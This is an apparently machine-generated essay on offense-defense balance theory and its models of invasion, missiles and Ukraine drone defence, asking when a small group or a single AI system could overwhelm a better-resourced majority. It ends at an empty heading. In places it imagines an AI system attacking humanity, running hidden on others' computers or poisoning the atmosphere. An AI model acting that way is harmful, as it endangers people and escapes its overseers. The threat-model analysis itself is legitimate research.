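# The Offense-Defense Balance and AI: When a Small Group Can Overwhelm a Better-Resourced Majority

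## What the offense-defense balance means

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against one. Scholars of international security developed the idea to explain wars between states, and at first used it only to describe how hard it is for one state to defeat another's army and take its land. Writers on cybersecurity later applied it to attacks on computer networks. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) also consider it for missiles, terrorist groups, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. They expect AI to multiply both the weapons that armies can field and the software flaws that hackers can find.

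Developers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the governments and firms on their side, hold most of the money, computing power and skill. The hope is that this advantage will be enough to prevent one, which depends partly on the offense-defense balance. Suppose this majority, the many, holds 99% of all the resources that matter, and the few, a small group or a single AI system that is able and willing to attack, holds the remaining 1%. Under what conditions could the few still cause a catastrophe?

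In a pitched battle, the side with far more resources nearly always wins. But a city can spend ten thousand times as much on its fire brigade as an arsonist spends on matches and still lose a building, though one arsonist won't destroy every building. The outcome therefore depends not only on each side's share of resources but also on what the attacker is trying to do and how much each side gets for its money. Theorists of the offense-defense balance have been trying to work out roughly this since the 1970s.

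### Four definitions

In a 1978 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as the foundation of the subject, the political scientist Robert Jervis split the relative ease of attack and defence into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each extra dollar its neighbour spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. Jervis cared about both because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave its neighbours less safe. The dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, because each state has more to fear from the others' weapons and more reason to strike first.

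Most later definitions keep only the spending component. Sean Lynn-Jones gave the plainest version in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a defender that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

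The two definitions agree for a single war but can differ as budgets grow. Lynn-Jones's ratio is the same for all budgets, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is defined for what the defender has actually deployed, so it may change if the defender deploys more. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this makes the balance a function of the defender's spending rather than a constant.

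Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, offers a measure of a different kind: the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target state with comparable resources. Here the analyst fixes the resources and asks about the outcome. (The same footnote also gives the measure in its other direction, as the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest.)

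Van Evera notes that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. A claim that a technology "favours the offense" can therefore mean that attackers can now win with fewer resources than defenders have, or only that attacking takes fewer resources than it did but still more than defending. If attackers once needed three times the defender's resources and now need twice as many, the balance has shifted towards offense, but a group with 1% of the resources still has far too few to win.

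Jervis's other component was the advantage of moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do so too. An example from Van Evera helps show why. Suppose one state has twice its rival's forces, and a surprise attack by the weaker side would reverse the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, the reversal matters little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the reversal decides which side can conquer the other. The surprise attack changes the force ratio equally in both cases, but its importance depends on how large an advantage in forces an attacker needs, which is the spending component. The two components therefore interact, but an analyst who combines them into one number can no longer tell whether attacking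 is cheap or waiting is dangerous.

### The success function and its two measures

All these definitions compress a fuller description, and Garfinkel and Dafoe write that description down. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S how successful the attack is. A success function F then gives, for any pair of investments, the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

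The E stands for expectation, the average over the different ways the attack might go. Economists call such formulas contest success functions and use them to study competition and conflict. Lynn-Jones's definition and Glaser and Kaufmann's both assume that an attack either succeeds or fails and that the two budgets determine which. The formula drops this assumption, which is tolerable for a war of conquest but fits badly with a cyberattack on another country's infrastructure, where the attacker might black out one town or ten and cannot know beforehand.

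The analyst still has to decide what the variables stand for. Success in a land war could be the area captured, its economic value, or a simple yes or no. Investment could be money, capabilities such as the number of armoured divisions, or the welfare a side loses by making the effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold that none of these measures of investment is best for every purpose, because welfare is often what matters for strategy but is hard to measure, while money is easy to count but may need further assumptions to interpret.

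From F they derive two measures. The first starts from a level of success, call it s, and asks how cheaply the attacker could reach it:

R(s, D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success is the defender's spending, D, divided by the smallest attacking budget that gives an expected success of s against it. Investment ratio is a handier name. A higher value means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones puts the attacker's investment over the defender's, so his 3:1 becomes an investment ratio of one third.

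The second measure, success-from-a-ratio, is how well the attacker can expect to do if the defender spends r times as much.

F(D/r, D)

This generalises Van Evera's probability of conquest, which is roughly the case where r is 1.

If both sides spend everything they have on this one contest, the majority spends 99 units against 1. The few then reach a given level of success if the investment ratio for that level is 99 or more, and otherwise fall short of it. A ratio of 99 is very far from one third, so under that assumption the majority's position looks comfortable. But the majority also has hospitals to run and products to sell. If it devotes 2% of its resources to defence against this attack while the few devote everything to it, the spending is about 2 to 1, and an investment ratio of 2 is enough for the attacker. The formula should therefore use what each side spends on the contest, which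 may be far from 99 to 1 even when responsible developers hold 99% of the resources.

A toy example shows how the measures behave. One of the simplest success functions makes the attacker's success equal to its share of total spending:

F(A, D) = A / (A + D)

An attacker who spends 1 against the defender's 99 then has an expected success of 1%. The investment ratio is 99 for a success of 1% and 1 for a success of one half. These numbers stay the same if both sides double their budgets, but that is specific to this toy model. Garfinkel and Dafoe model invasions and attacks through unknown software flaws, and find that growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. An investment ratio measured at today's budgets may therefore be wrong for future budgets, even if both sides' budgets grow in proportion.

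The function alone doesn't determine whether an expected success of 1% is worrying, because that depends on what S measures. If S is the share of a country's territory that changes hands, the defender can expect to lose 1% of its land. If S is the chance of killing most of the population, 1% is terrible, and an attack with that chance every year for fifty years would succeed at least once with a probability of about 40%. An average treats a certain small loss and a small chance of total loss alike, so anyone interested in catastrophe has to define success as the catastrophe itself and consider its probability.

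### No single balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and changing any of the three can change the result. A period or a technology therefore has no single offense-defense balance. Artillery that cannot capture a city may still be able to destroy it. A country that no army could invade may run its power stations on software that a skilled hacker could break into. The actors can be a particular pair, such as England and France, or a typical pair in a system of states, such as nineteenth-century Europe, and the Channel alone is reason to expect the balance to differ between the two cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that most discussions of how "the" balance has changed through history are really about European states trying to capture territory.

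On this view, no one can judge whether "AI favours the offense" is true or false without specifying an attacker, a defender, a method and a goal.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

The political scientist Jack Levy surveyed the literature in 1984 and concluded that the concept was too vague and too broad to be useful in theoretical work. The definitions above give him some support. Writers had used the same phrase for the cost of conquest, the probability of conquest and the advantage of striking first, and a weapon could change one of these without changing the others.

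Glaser and Kaufmann were replying to two such criticisms, that the field had no accepted definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. They answered the first with their cost ratio and the second by arguing that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance. They also conceded that their approach might set off new criticism, and it did so within the year. In *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*, James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged their article and Van Evera's, and Glaser, Kaufmann and Van Evera defended their work.

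Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, distinguishes the criticisms of the two articles. Van Evera counts technology, military doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy as parts of the balance. Critics replied that nobody can measure a quantity with so many components. They also called the theory circular, because once the balance includes everything that makes conquest feasible, the claim that wars are more likely when conquest is easy predicts little. Critics of Glaser and Kaufmann argued that a ratio of costs leaves out interaction effects (how one side's choices alter what the other side's forces can do) and confuses the balance with power and skill.

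The reply to Levy seems right about the definition, since a cost ratio for a stated goal is not vague. But the investment ratio is harder to measure than the reply implies, because its denominator is the cost of the cheapest attack that would have worked, and nobody observes that. The historical record contains only attacks that succeeded, often with more forces than they needed, and attacks that failed. Land wars at least provide many examples of both. For an attack that no one has tried, the estimate has to come from a model and can be no better than the model. The complaint about skill also applies to small groups, and it may matter more for them than for states. Two groups with the same budget can differ enormously in what they can build, and a measure in dollars hides that difference, which is what an analyst most wants to know.

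Lynn-Jones takes a position between the camps. He finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he advises scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance and accept that there are several (global, regional and between pairs of states), each with its own theory. This is a problem for anyone who wanted one general law of war and peace, but much less of a problem for someone who wants to know whether a certain kind of group could carry out a certain kind of attack. The same is true of the tests that Lynn-Jones reports, in which critics compared versions of the balance with the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and concluded that the theory failed. If the critics are right, easy conquest does not explain wars very well, but one can still ask how easy an attack is.

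### From two states to the few and the many

These theories assume that the attacker is a state much like its victim. It has land and an army, wants more land, and expects to still exist afterwards. The literature on states has not gone far beyond such attackers. A review from Air University Press criticizes an anthology of the theory for leaving out authors who had tried to extend it to revolutions and ethnic conflict. The review treats this omission as some support for critics who doubt that the theory holds across the whole spectrum of conflict. Applying the concept to a small group or an AI system changes at least three things.

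An attacker may want only to destroy. Van Evera uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, which excludes attacks that seize nothing. That restriction makes sense for conquest, because holding ground against people who want it back takes a large share of the conqueror's resources. A group that wants to poison a reservoir doesn't need to hold ground, and it doesn't need to defeat the defending army if it can reach the reservoir without meeting it. An investment ratio taken from wars of conquest is therefore a poor guide to the resources that destruction requires, and will often make the attack look harder than it is.

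Such an attacker may also have nothing to lose that the defender can reach. Van Evera discusses an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that easy conquest might make states more careful, because a state that starts a war then runs a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera considers the logic sound but finds very few leaders in the historical record who reasoned that way. The argument also applies only to attackers who own something that others could conquer. A hidden cell has no territory to lose, and neither does an AI system running on other people's computers, although the system needs those computers and their owners can switch them off if they know it is there.

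The danger also depends on the number of possible attackers. A state can list its hostile neighbours and watch them, but if a dangerous capability becomes cheap, the possible attackers may include thousands of people whom nobody has heard of. Suppose a thousand groups each try once, independently, with one chance in a thousand of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But attackers who rely on the same tool will tend to fail together when a defender finds the remedy for it, and then the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing to the risk from the first. Even so, the success function for one attacker and one defender leaves out the number of attackers, and the danger to the majority can rise with that number even if each attacker remains as weak as before.

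Some of the changes help the majority. A small group has to work in secret, can seldom rehearse, and may lack a skill it cannot buy. The majority can pool what it learns from each attempted attack. Which factor matters most varies greatly between kinds of attack.

### Five questions

The five questions below are a way to compare contests between a small group and a majority, whether the weapon is an army, a virus or software. The literature has no agreed checklist for these contests.

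1. Is one success enough? A burglar who gets into one house in a hundred has not harmed the city much, and the police can live with that rate. If a single success is the catastrophe, the defender needs a perfect record over every attempt by every attacker, and the figure to watch is the chance of at least one success. An average success rate will mislead.

2. Can the defence cover every target? The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attack could succeed: stretches of border, lines of code, people who might open the door. An attacker needs one uncovered point, and can concentrate everything on it, while the defender has to spread its effort over all of them. This favours the few only as long as gaps remain. If the surface is small enough, or the defender rich enough, to cover all of it (a state called saturation), then further effort gains the attacker nothing, and the majority's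 wealth finally tells.

3. Does the damage outgrow what the attacker put in? A bullet does its harm once, and an attacker who wants twice the harm needs about twice the bullets. A fire spreads through the neighbourhood on fuel that the neighbours supplied. Where harm feeds itself in this way, the size of the attacker's budget says little about the size of the disaster, and what counts is whether the defender can stop the growth once it has begun.

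4. Does the defence arrive in time? F(A, D) has no clock in it. Spending that would defeat the attack, but that produces a vaccine or a repaired program a month after the attack, belongs in D on paper and is worth nothing on the day. Much then depends on lead time, the period between the first developer's reaching a capability and its becoming available to the few, and on what the defender gets done during it.

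5. Can the defender find, stop or deter the attacker beforehand? Everything above concerns an attack that someone has launched. The many may be able to arrest the group, deny it materials, or threaten a cost that it is unwilling to bear, which is what deterrence means. A success function with a hopeless value for the defender is bearable if no one who could exploit it ever gets to try. But arrest and threats both need an attacker whom the defender can identify, and threats also need one who minds the consequences.

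## Invading armies, and whether the balance has moved in history

An army that attacks across a border usually has a harder job than the army holding it, because its soldiers have to advance in the open while the defenders can stay behind cover. A long-standing rule of thumb says that to break through at a given point, the attacker needs about three times the defender's force there. The rule applies to one stretch of the front, not to whole armies, so it differs from Lynn-Jones's 3:1, which compared what two states spent. An army that is smaller overall can still have three to one somewhere if it masses its troops there while the defender spreads its own along the border.

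The three-to-one rule has weaker support than its fame suggests. *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) lists the 1980s articles in which John Mearsheimer, Joshua Epstein and other analysts argued over the rule and over whether NATO could hold Central Europe. The institute, which collects data on past battles, has also compared the rule with 752 division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991. In a group of thirty of these, mostly from the First World War, there were seven in which the attacker had only 0.67 to 0.99 times the defender's force, and the attacker won two of them. Seven battles is a small sample, but the two wins show that three to one is not a strict requirement. The institute also complains that nobody has proved the planning ratios in a US Army field manual, and that it is unclear whether they apply to manpower, firepower or combat power. Most of what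 follows depends only on the attacker needing some local advantage, whatever its exact size.

If local advantage decides battles, it matters how densely the defender can man its front. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart was the first to study this in any depth, in 1960. He argued that a front needs a certain number of troops for its length. With fewer, an attacker can break through by massing against a gap or weak stretch. Stephen Biddle and colleagues later built a model with several dozen parameters and found that larger forces help the attacker take ground when both sides are thinly spread, but hinder it above a certain level. Van Evera noticed the same reversal in history. Revolutionary France's mass armies were good at conquest because they could bypass border forts without leaving most of their men behind for sieges. By the First World War,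 armies were so large that they covered the whole western front, and an attacker had no flank to go around.

In Van Evera's judgement, European elites between 1890 and 1918 thought conquest was very easy when it was in fact very hard. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre wanted a larger standing army because reservists would need three to four weeks to mobilise, and by then "the affair will already have been settled". The war that began the next year lasted more than four years. Machine guns, accurate fast-firing rifles, barbed wire and trenches had made defenders much stronger at any point of attack. Railways let defenders reinforce that point faster than the invader could, since the invader often had a different track gauge and the retreating side destroyed the lines. Professionals with strong reasons to judge correctly were wrong about which side the new weapons favoured, so confident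 claims about the balance for a weapon that nobody has yet used in a major war deserve some suspicion.

### The invasion model

Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion with a success function that has three fixed numbers. N is the number of points along the front where the attacker might strike. M is the largest force useful at one point; beyond it, vehicles get in each other's way and enemy artillery becomes more effective. B is the force ratio the attacker needs to break through at a point. The function takes the total sizes of the attacking and defending armies, A and D, and gives the size of the force that gets past the line.

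The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker does the opposite. It fills one point up to the limit M, then a second, and so on until it runs out of troops. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that these two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. At each point the attacker has to destroy all the defenders, and loses B soldiers for each one. Whatever remains of the attacking force goes through:

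E[S] = Σ max{0, aᵢ − B · min(M, D/N)}

Here aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, and the sum runs over all N points.

Suppose a defender must guard 10 points (N = 10), each defending unit destroys 2 attacking units (B = 2), and the attacker can usefully send at most 1 unit to any point (M = 1). If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 through in total. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, enough to destroy the most the attacker can usefully send there, so nothing gets through even though the armies are still equal.

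| Defender's force | Force that gets through if the attacker is equal | Force that gets through if the attacker has a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The limit M causes the reversal. Without it, the attacker would put its entire army at one point, however large the army was, and in the equal case 80% of it would always get through, so growth would always help the attacker. With the limit, extra attackers have to go to other points, while extra defenders strengthen the line at every point.

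The last column matters more for the few. An attacker with 0.5 units against 2 who concentrates them all at one point loses 0.4 and gets 0.1 through. More generally, while the front is still thin enough to break, some of the attacking force gets through whenever A/D is greater than B/N, which here is one fifth. An attacker well below parity can therefore break the line, but only down to that ratio. With 1 unit against 99 and B = 2, the front would need more than 198 separate points of attack, or more than 297 under a three-to-one rule. It is hard to imagine a land border with that many places where an army could attack, though other attack surfaces may be much larger.

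An attacker that breaks through can also still lose. In this example, 0.1 units get through, while the defender has lost 0.2 and still has 1.8, eighteen times the attacking force that got through. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the size of the breakthrough as a rough proxy for what the attacker can then achieve, which seems fair when the attacker wants to take land and the armies are of similar size. If the attacker only wants to destroy something just behind the line, 0.1 units might be enough.

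The weak attacker also depends heavily on surprise. The defender has 0.2 units at the point of attack and would need only 0.25 to stop it completely, so even a slight hint about the location would be enough. The model assumes no such hints, no reinforcements during the battle, and no differences between points. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax their assumptions in turn and report that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism intact, but they check only whether the pattern survives, not the exact ratio at which a small force gets through.

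### When growth helps the attacker first and the defender later

Garfinkel and Dafoe then ask what produces offensive-then-defensive scaling in general. They give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it, although the pattern can also arise without them:

- Local defence superiority: at a point that the defender covers as fully as possible, an attack achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
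- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender at one point or more, and gains something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something significant if it succeeds at even one.

These conditions produce the pattern as both budgets grow in proportion. An attacker who invests nothing achieves nothing. At first, growth opens gaps that the attacker can use, and by the last condition one gap is enough to matter. With still larger budgets, the defender covers every point, so every local attack fails and the whole attack fails. The same conditions hold in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for unknown software flaws. An analyst applying this result to a new kind of attack has to ask whether saturation is possible, because if it isn't, the later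 defensive phase may never arrive.

France's defenses had not reached saturation in 1940. The Maginot Line, its fortifications in the east, did not cover France's border with Belgium and was not extended along Belgium's border with Germany. The German plan took advantage of this gap. Cost seems to have been an important reason for it, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been better off if both France and Germany had spent twice as much. Extending a wall from half a border to all of it far more than doubles its value, because attackers can no longer go around it.

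Germany had worked out how to use tanks before most of its rivals had. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, therefore thinks that another common explanation for the fall of France, that tanks had given attackers the advantage, confuses the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. If every army had used tanks well, defence might have been strong, which is how scholars described the tank-filled front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact decades later. Fearon's distinction seems correct, and it affects forecasts because the advantage disappears once others copy the innovation, although France lost before it had caught up.

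In Normandy in 1944 the Allies had to create the gap themselves, with a long disinformation campaign about where they would land that forced the German army to spread out over all the plausible sites. In the model's terms, the deception raised N. It gave the Allies a large local superiority, but they still suffered several times the defenders' casualties because landing from the sea is so difficult. They were also close to the limit M, with troops and vehicles congesting Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger armies on both sides Germany could have held every site comfortably, and that with much smaller ones the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland.

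For a majority with most of the resources, invasion is one of the easier threats to handle. One breach is seldom catastrophic, because the invader still has to beat the rest of the defending army and hold what it takes. A front is finite, so a rich defender can cover all of it. Large armies take weeks to mobilise and are hard to hide, even when the place of attack stays secret, and a state that sends one has territory of its own to lose. The majority's main worry would be that small gains lead to large ones, since, as Van Evera points out, states can use the resources from one conquest for the next when conquest is easy. But an army with a hundredth of the defender's strength would have to win somewhere before it could grow this way.

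### Does the balance ever really change?

Van Evera describes the balance shifting repeatedly between offence and defence. Fortresses and cavalry favoured the defence in the late Middle Ages, until cannon made fortresses vulnerable. Better fortification restored the defence's advantage in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and then France's mass armies weakened it again. Trenches and machine guns stopped attackers in the First World War, but motorised armour let them advance again by the Second. After 1945, nuclear weapons gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

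Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little sign in the data that the balance has changed much. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, and it was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. He argues similarly that although computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, hackers have neither taken over the world's networks nor disappeared, and no major state has a decisive advantage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable effect on the frequency of biological attacks or the damage they do. In his view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why AI would differ from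 these earlier technologies.

His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is also a defender. An invading state has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. If a technology makes attack easier, everyone becomes better at attacking and more exposed to attack, so relative power may hardly change.

But deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that the theory makes no clear prediction about total deaths. Easy conquest should lead to more wars, but strong defence should make wars longer, as it did in 1914.

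Fearon proposes to judge the balance by how roughly equal opponents fight. He takes long wars of attrition as a sign that defence is strong, and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that offence is strong. By this test, defence dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789 and was weaker from 1815 to 1914, yet the earlier period had more wars, and they were bloodier on average. Fearon's explanation is that rulers are more cautious when conquest is easy. An eighteenth-century king could fight at the edge of his territory with little fear for his throne, whereas after Napoleon, going to war more often meant risking everything.

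Van Evera classes most of the nineteenth century as favourable to defenders, partly because he counts British diplomacy as part of the balance. Fearon admits that his test has a weakness too, because an invention that made battles more decisive for both attackers and defenders would look like a shift towards offence. But if he is even partly right, stronger defence can mean more deaths, and a flat death rate does not rule out large shifts in the balance.

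O'Keefe suggests judging the balance by territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. That would suggest a long trend towards offence, but the evidence is weak because better roads and administration also let a government hold more land.

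The vertical axis of Tabarrok's graph is logarithmic, so a rise from 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people takes up the same space as a rise from 0.01 to 1. O'Keefe agrees with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that this makes the record look more stable than it was, but still finds the lack of a trend interesting. O'Keefe also reads the graph as showing that the worst wars have become deadlier, since no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 and several in each later century did. A commenter replied that local wars may always have been this destructive for the countries in them. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed 4.5% of the population, which adds little to a world total, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once. This may well explain the trend without deadlier weapons, though it would still mean that more of humanity now suffers its worst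 wars at the same time.

Even a perfect record of past deaths would be weak evidence about an event that can happen only once. If the chance of a war that ends civilisation were 0.1% a year, there would be a 54% chance of going 613 years without one, but the risk over the next century would still be nearly 10%. The record is weaker still because nobody would be compiling it after such a war. The writer Gwern Branwen adds, in reply to Tabarrok, that the graph doesn't reflect weapons that states could have built but never did, such as bombs of several gigatons. These went unbuilt because sane governments had no use for them, and fewer than ten governments have ever been able to make that choice.

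Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend is a good reason to expect some stability between states, but a much weaker reason to expect it when the attacker is a small group. Wei Dai, another commenter, notes that somebody who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen isn't defending anything. David Manheim goes further and argues that if the need to defend kept the past stable, a weapon whose user has no such need should worry people more. O'Keefe makes the same argument about an AI system that poisons the atmosphere and doesn't need to breathe. The balance between states can also move separately from the balance between a state and one angry person. Ben Stewart accepts that new technology may not change how often large wars happen, but says it can still give small groups a cheap way to do expensive damage, as improvised explosives did for terrorists.

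A more general argument for stability is that the balance returns to equilibrium. When an attack gets cheaper, the owners of valuable targets spend more on protection until the attack is no longer worthwhile. Van Evera describes one such correction, in which states cooperate more closely against aggressors when conquest is easy. But he thinks other effects outweigh it, because states also buy more offensive weapons at such times and attackers can overrun a country before its allies arrive.

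When defenders do adapt, they have to pay for it, and death counts don't measure that spending. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that, over at least the last half-century, building and maintaining armed forces has reduced human welfare far more than war has. They had to project the total welfare losses from most wars using battle deaths and a set of case studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a stable death rate may be partly the result of military spending. Tabarrok himself reports that US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, nearly a fivefold increase.

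Equilibrium can also take a long time to return. The commenter johnburidan accepts that it returns in the long run, but asks how long that takes and how much harm people do in the meantime. He estimates that the Mongols' advantage in logistics lasted sixty years. O'Keefe points out that a temporary advantage is enough for an attacker who can use it to destroy or permanently subdue the other side. Many conquered peoples in history gained nothing when their conqueror later lost its advantage.

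Another commenter, finm, tentatively suggests that speed alone could favour attackers. If every step of attack and defence becomes ten times faster, the balance stays the same. But if people still have to approve each defensive step and take as long as before, a delay that used to be harmless may last longer than the attack.

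## Missiles and drones against a defended target

Growth on both sides eventually helps the defender against an invasion, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it does against missiles. They use a model from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's book *Combat Modeling*, in which a warship's only protection is to fire interceptors at incoming missiles.

The attacker fires A missiles. The defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly, so each missile faces D/A of them. Each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its missile. A missile gets through only if all the interceptors sent against it miss, and it then hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is therefore:

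E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose every missile that gets through hits the ship (Q = 1) and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile (P = 0.5). If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires 20 interceptors, each missile faces two interceptors and has a one in four chance of surviving both, so an average of 2.5 missiles hit the ship. If both sides double their numbers, each missile's chance of surviving stays the same, but the average rises to 5 hits. The ship can withstand no more hits than before, so in this model the attacker always gains when both sides grow by the same factor. To keep the average at 2.5 hits, the defender would need 60 interceptors against 20 missiles and 160 against 40.

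A much richer defender still does very well. With 100 interceptors against 10 missiles, it can fire ten at each missile, and the expected number of hits falls to about 0.01.

But suppose the same 100 interceptors are split evenly among ten ships instead of one. The ships are too far apart to help each other, and the attacker can send all 10 missiles at any one of them. The ship under attack then has only one interceptor per missile and can expect 5 hits. To get back to 0.01 expected hits, the defender would need 100 interceptors on every ship, or 1,000 in all. If an interceptor costs as much as a missile, a majority that outspends its attacker by 99 to 1 can protect about ten separate targets this well, but not a hundred.

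The majority could overcome this disadvantage if it could saturate the defence, but saturation is the one condition of the four for offensive-then-defensive scaling that missile defence probably fails. The ship would need enough interceptors to block every path a missile could take. It can store and launch only a limited number, and even with an unlimited supply, the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another.

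Garfinkel and Dafoe find saturation more plausible for defensive drones, which could hover in one area, coordinate their movements and attack several incoming drones in turn. They still call saturation far from certain. They were writing in 2019, when attacks by large swarms of armed drones were still speculative.

### What a cheap drone costs to stop

Since 2022 Russia has launched tens of thousands of one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets, at Ukraine. Most have been Shaheds, an Iranian design with a range of about 2,000 km. These attacks are the best available evidence on cheap weapons used in large numbers against a prepared defence, although the drones mostly arrive in waves of separate drones rather than as coordinated swarms.

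The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much Russia spends on Shahed drones for each target they hit. Its *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* covers launches up to December 2024 and assumes a price of $35,000 per drone, although published estimates run from $20,000 to $80,000. Fewer than one in ten drones hit its target, so each target struck cost Russia about $350,000. Russia's cheapest missile option cost around $1 million per target struck. CSIS couldn't separate real Shaheds from the cheaper decoys that Russia sends with them, so the drones' true cost per target may be lower.

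A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts that at about 85 times the cost of the drone it is fired at. This ratio is unrepresentative because Ukraine has many cheaper defences, such as machine guns and false satellite signals that send drones off course. It has also built small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and, according to President Zelenskyy, succeed more than 60% of the time. In February 2026 they accounted for over 70% of the Shahed drones brought down over Kyiv.

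If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting (P = 0.6), three will all miss about 6% of the time. Together they would cost $9,000 to $15,000, less than half the price of the target drone. The defender can now spend less than the attacker, at least where it has interceptors in place. But that price excludes the people and equipment that must be ready every night, including tens of thousands of acoustic sensors and over a thousand trained interceptor crews, according to Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*.

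Damage can also rise while the interception rate stays high. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia's weekly launches rose from an average of about 130 before September 2024 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months, and that hits rose almost tenfold, to about 110 a week. This roughly matches the missile formula, which predicts that when both sides grow, the share that gets through stays about the same while the number keeps rising. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, puts the interception rate that month at 91.5%. At that rate, about 640 drones would have got through, more than the roughly 400 a month that Russia was launching when its campaign began to escalate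 in 2024.

The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, concludes that in an industrial-scale war the attacker will almost always be able to send more than the defender can afford to stop. That seems right for Russia and Ukraine, since Russia's military budget is more than twice as large as Ukraine's. But a small group attacking a better-resourced majority would run out of drones first, because the majority has the factories.

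### The months when the defence is behind

Russia responded to the interceptors by making its drones faster. An ordinary Shahed flies at less than 200 km/h, while the jet-powered versions can reach about 500, too fast for most of the cheap interceptors to catch. Launches of these faster drones rose from about 450 in June 2026 to about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data obtained by Reuters. Manufacturers interviewed for ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) said they might need up to six months to build enough new interceptors and train pilots for them.

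In October 2026, Ukrainian forces brought down 89% of conventional drones but only 66% of jet-powered ones, so a jet drone was about three times as likely to escape, according to the General Staff figures in UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* reports that the rate for jet drones had risen to 77.4% by the last week of November. These are the defender's own counts, and outsiders can't easily check them in wartime. If they are roughly right, the switch to jet engines undid much of the defender's progress for several months before it began to catch up. A state attacked every night can learn from thousands of attempts, but a majority facing its first attack from a small group would have no such practice.

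### Guarding a city and guarding a country

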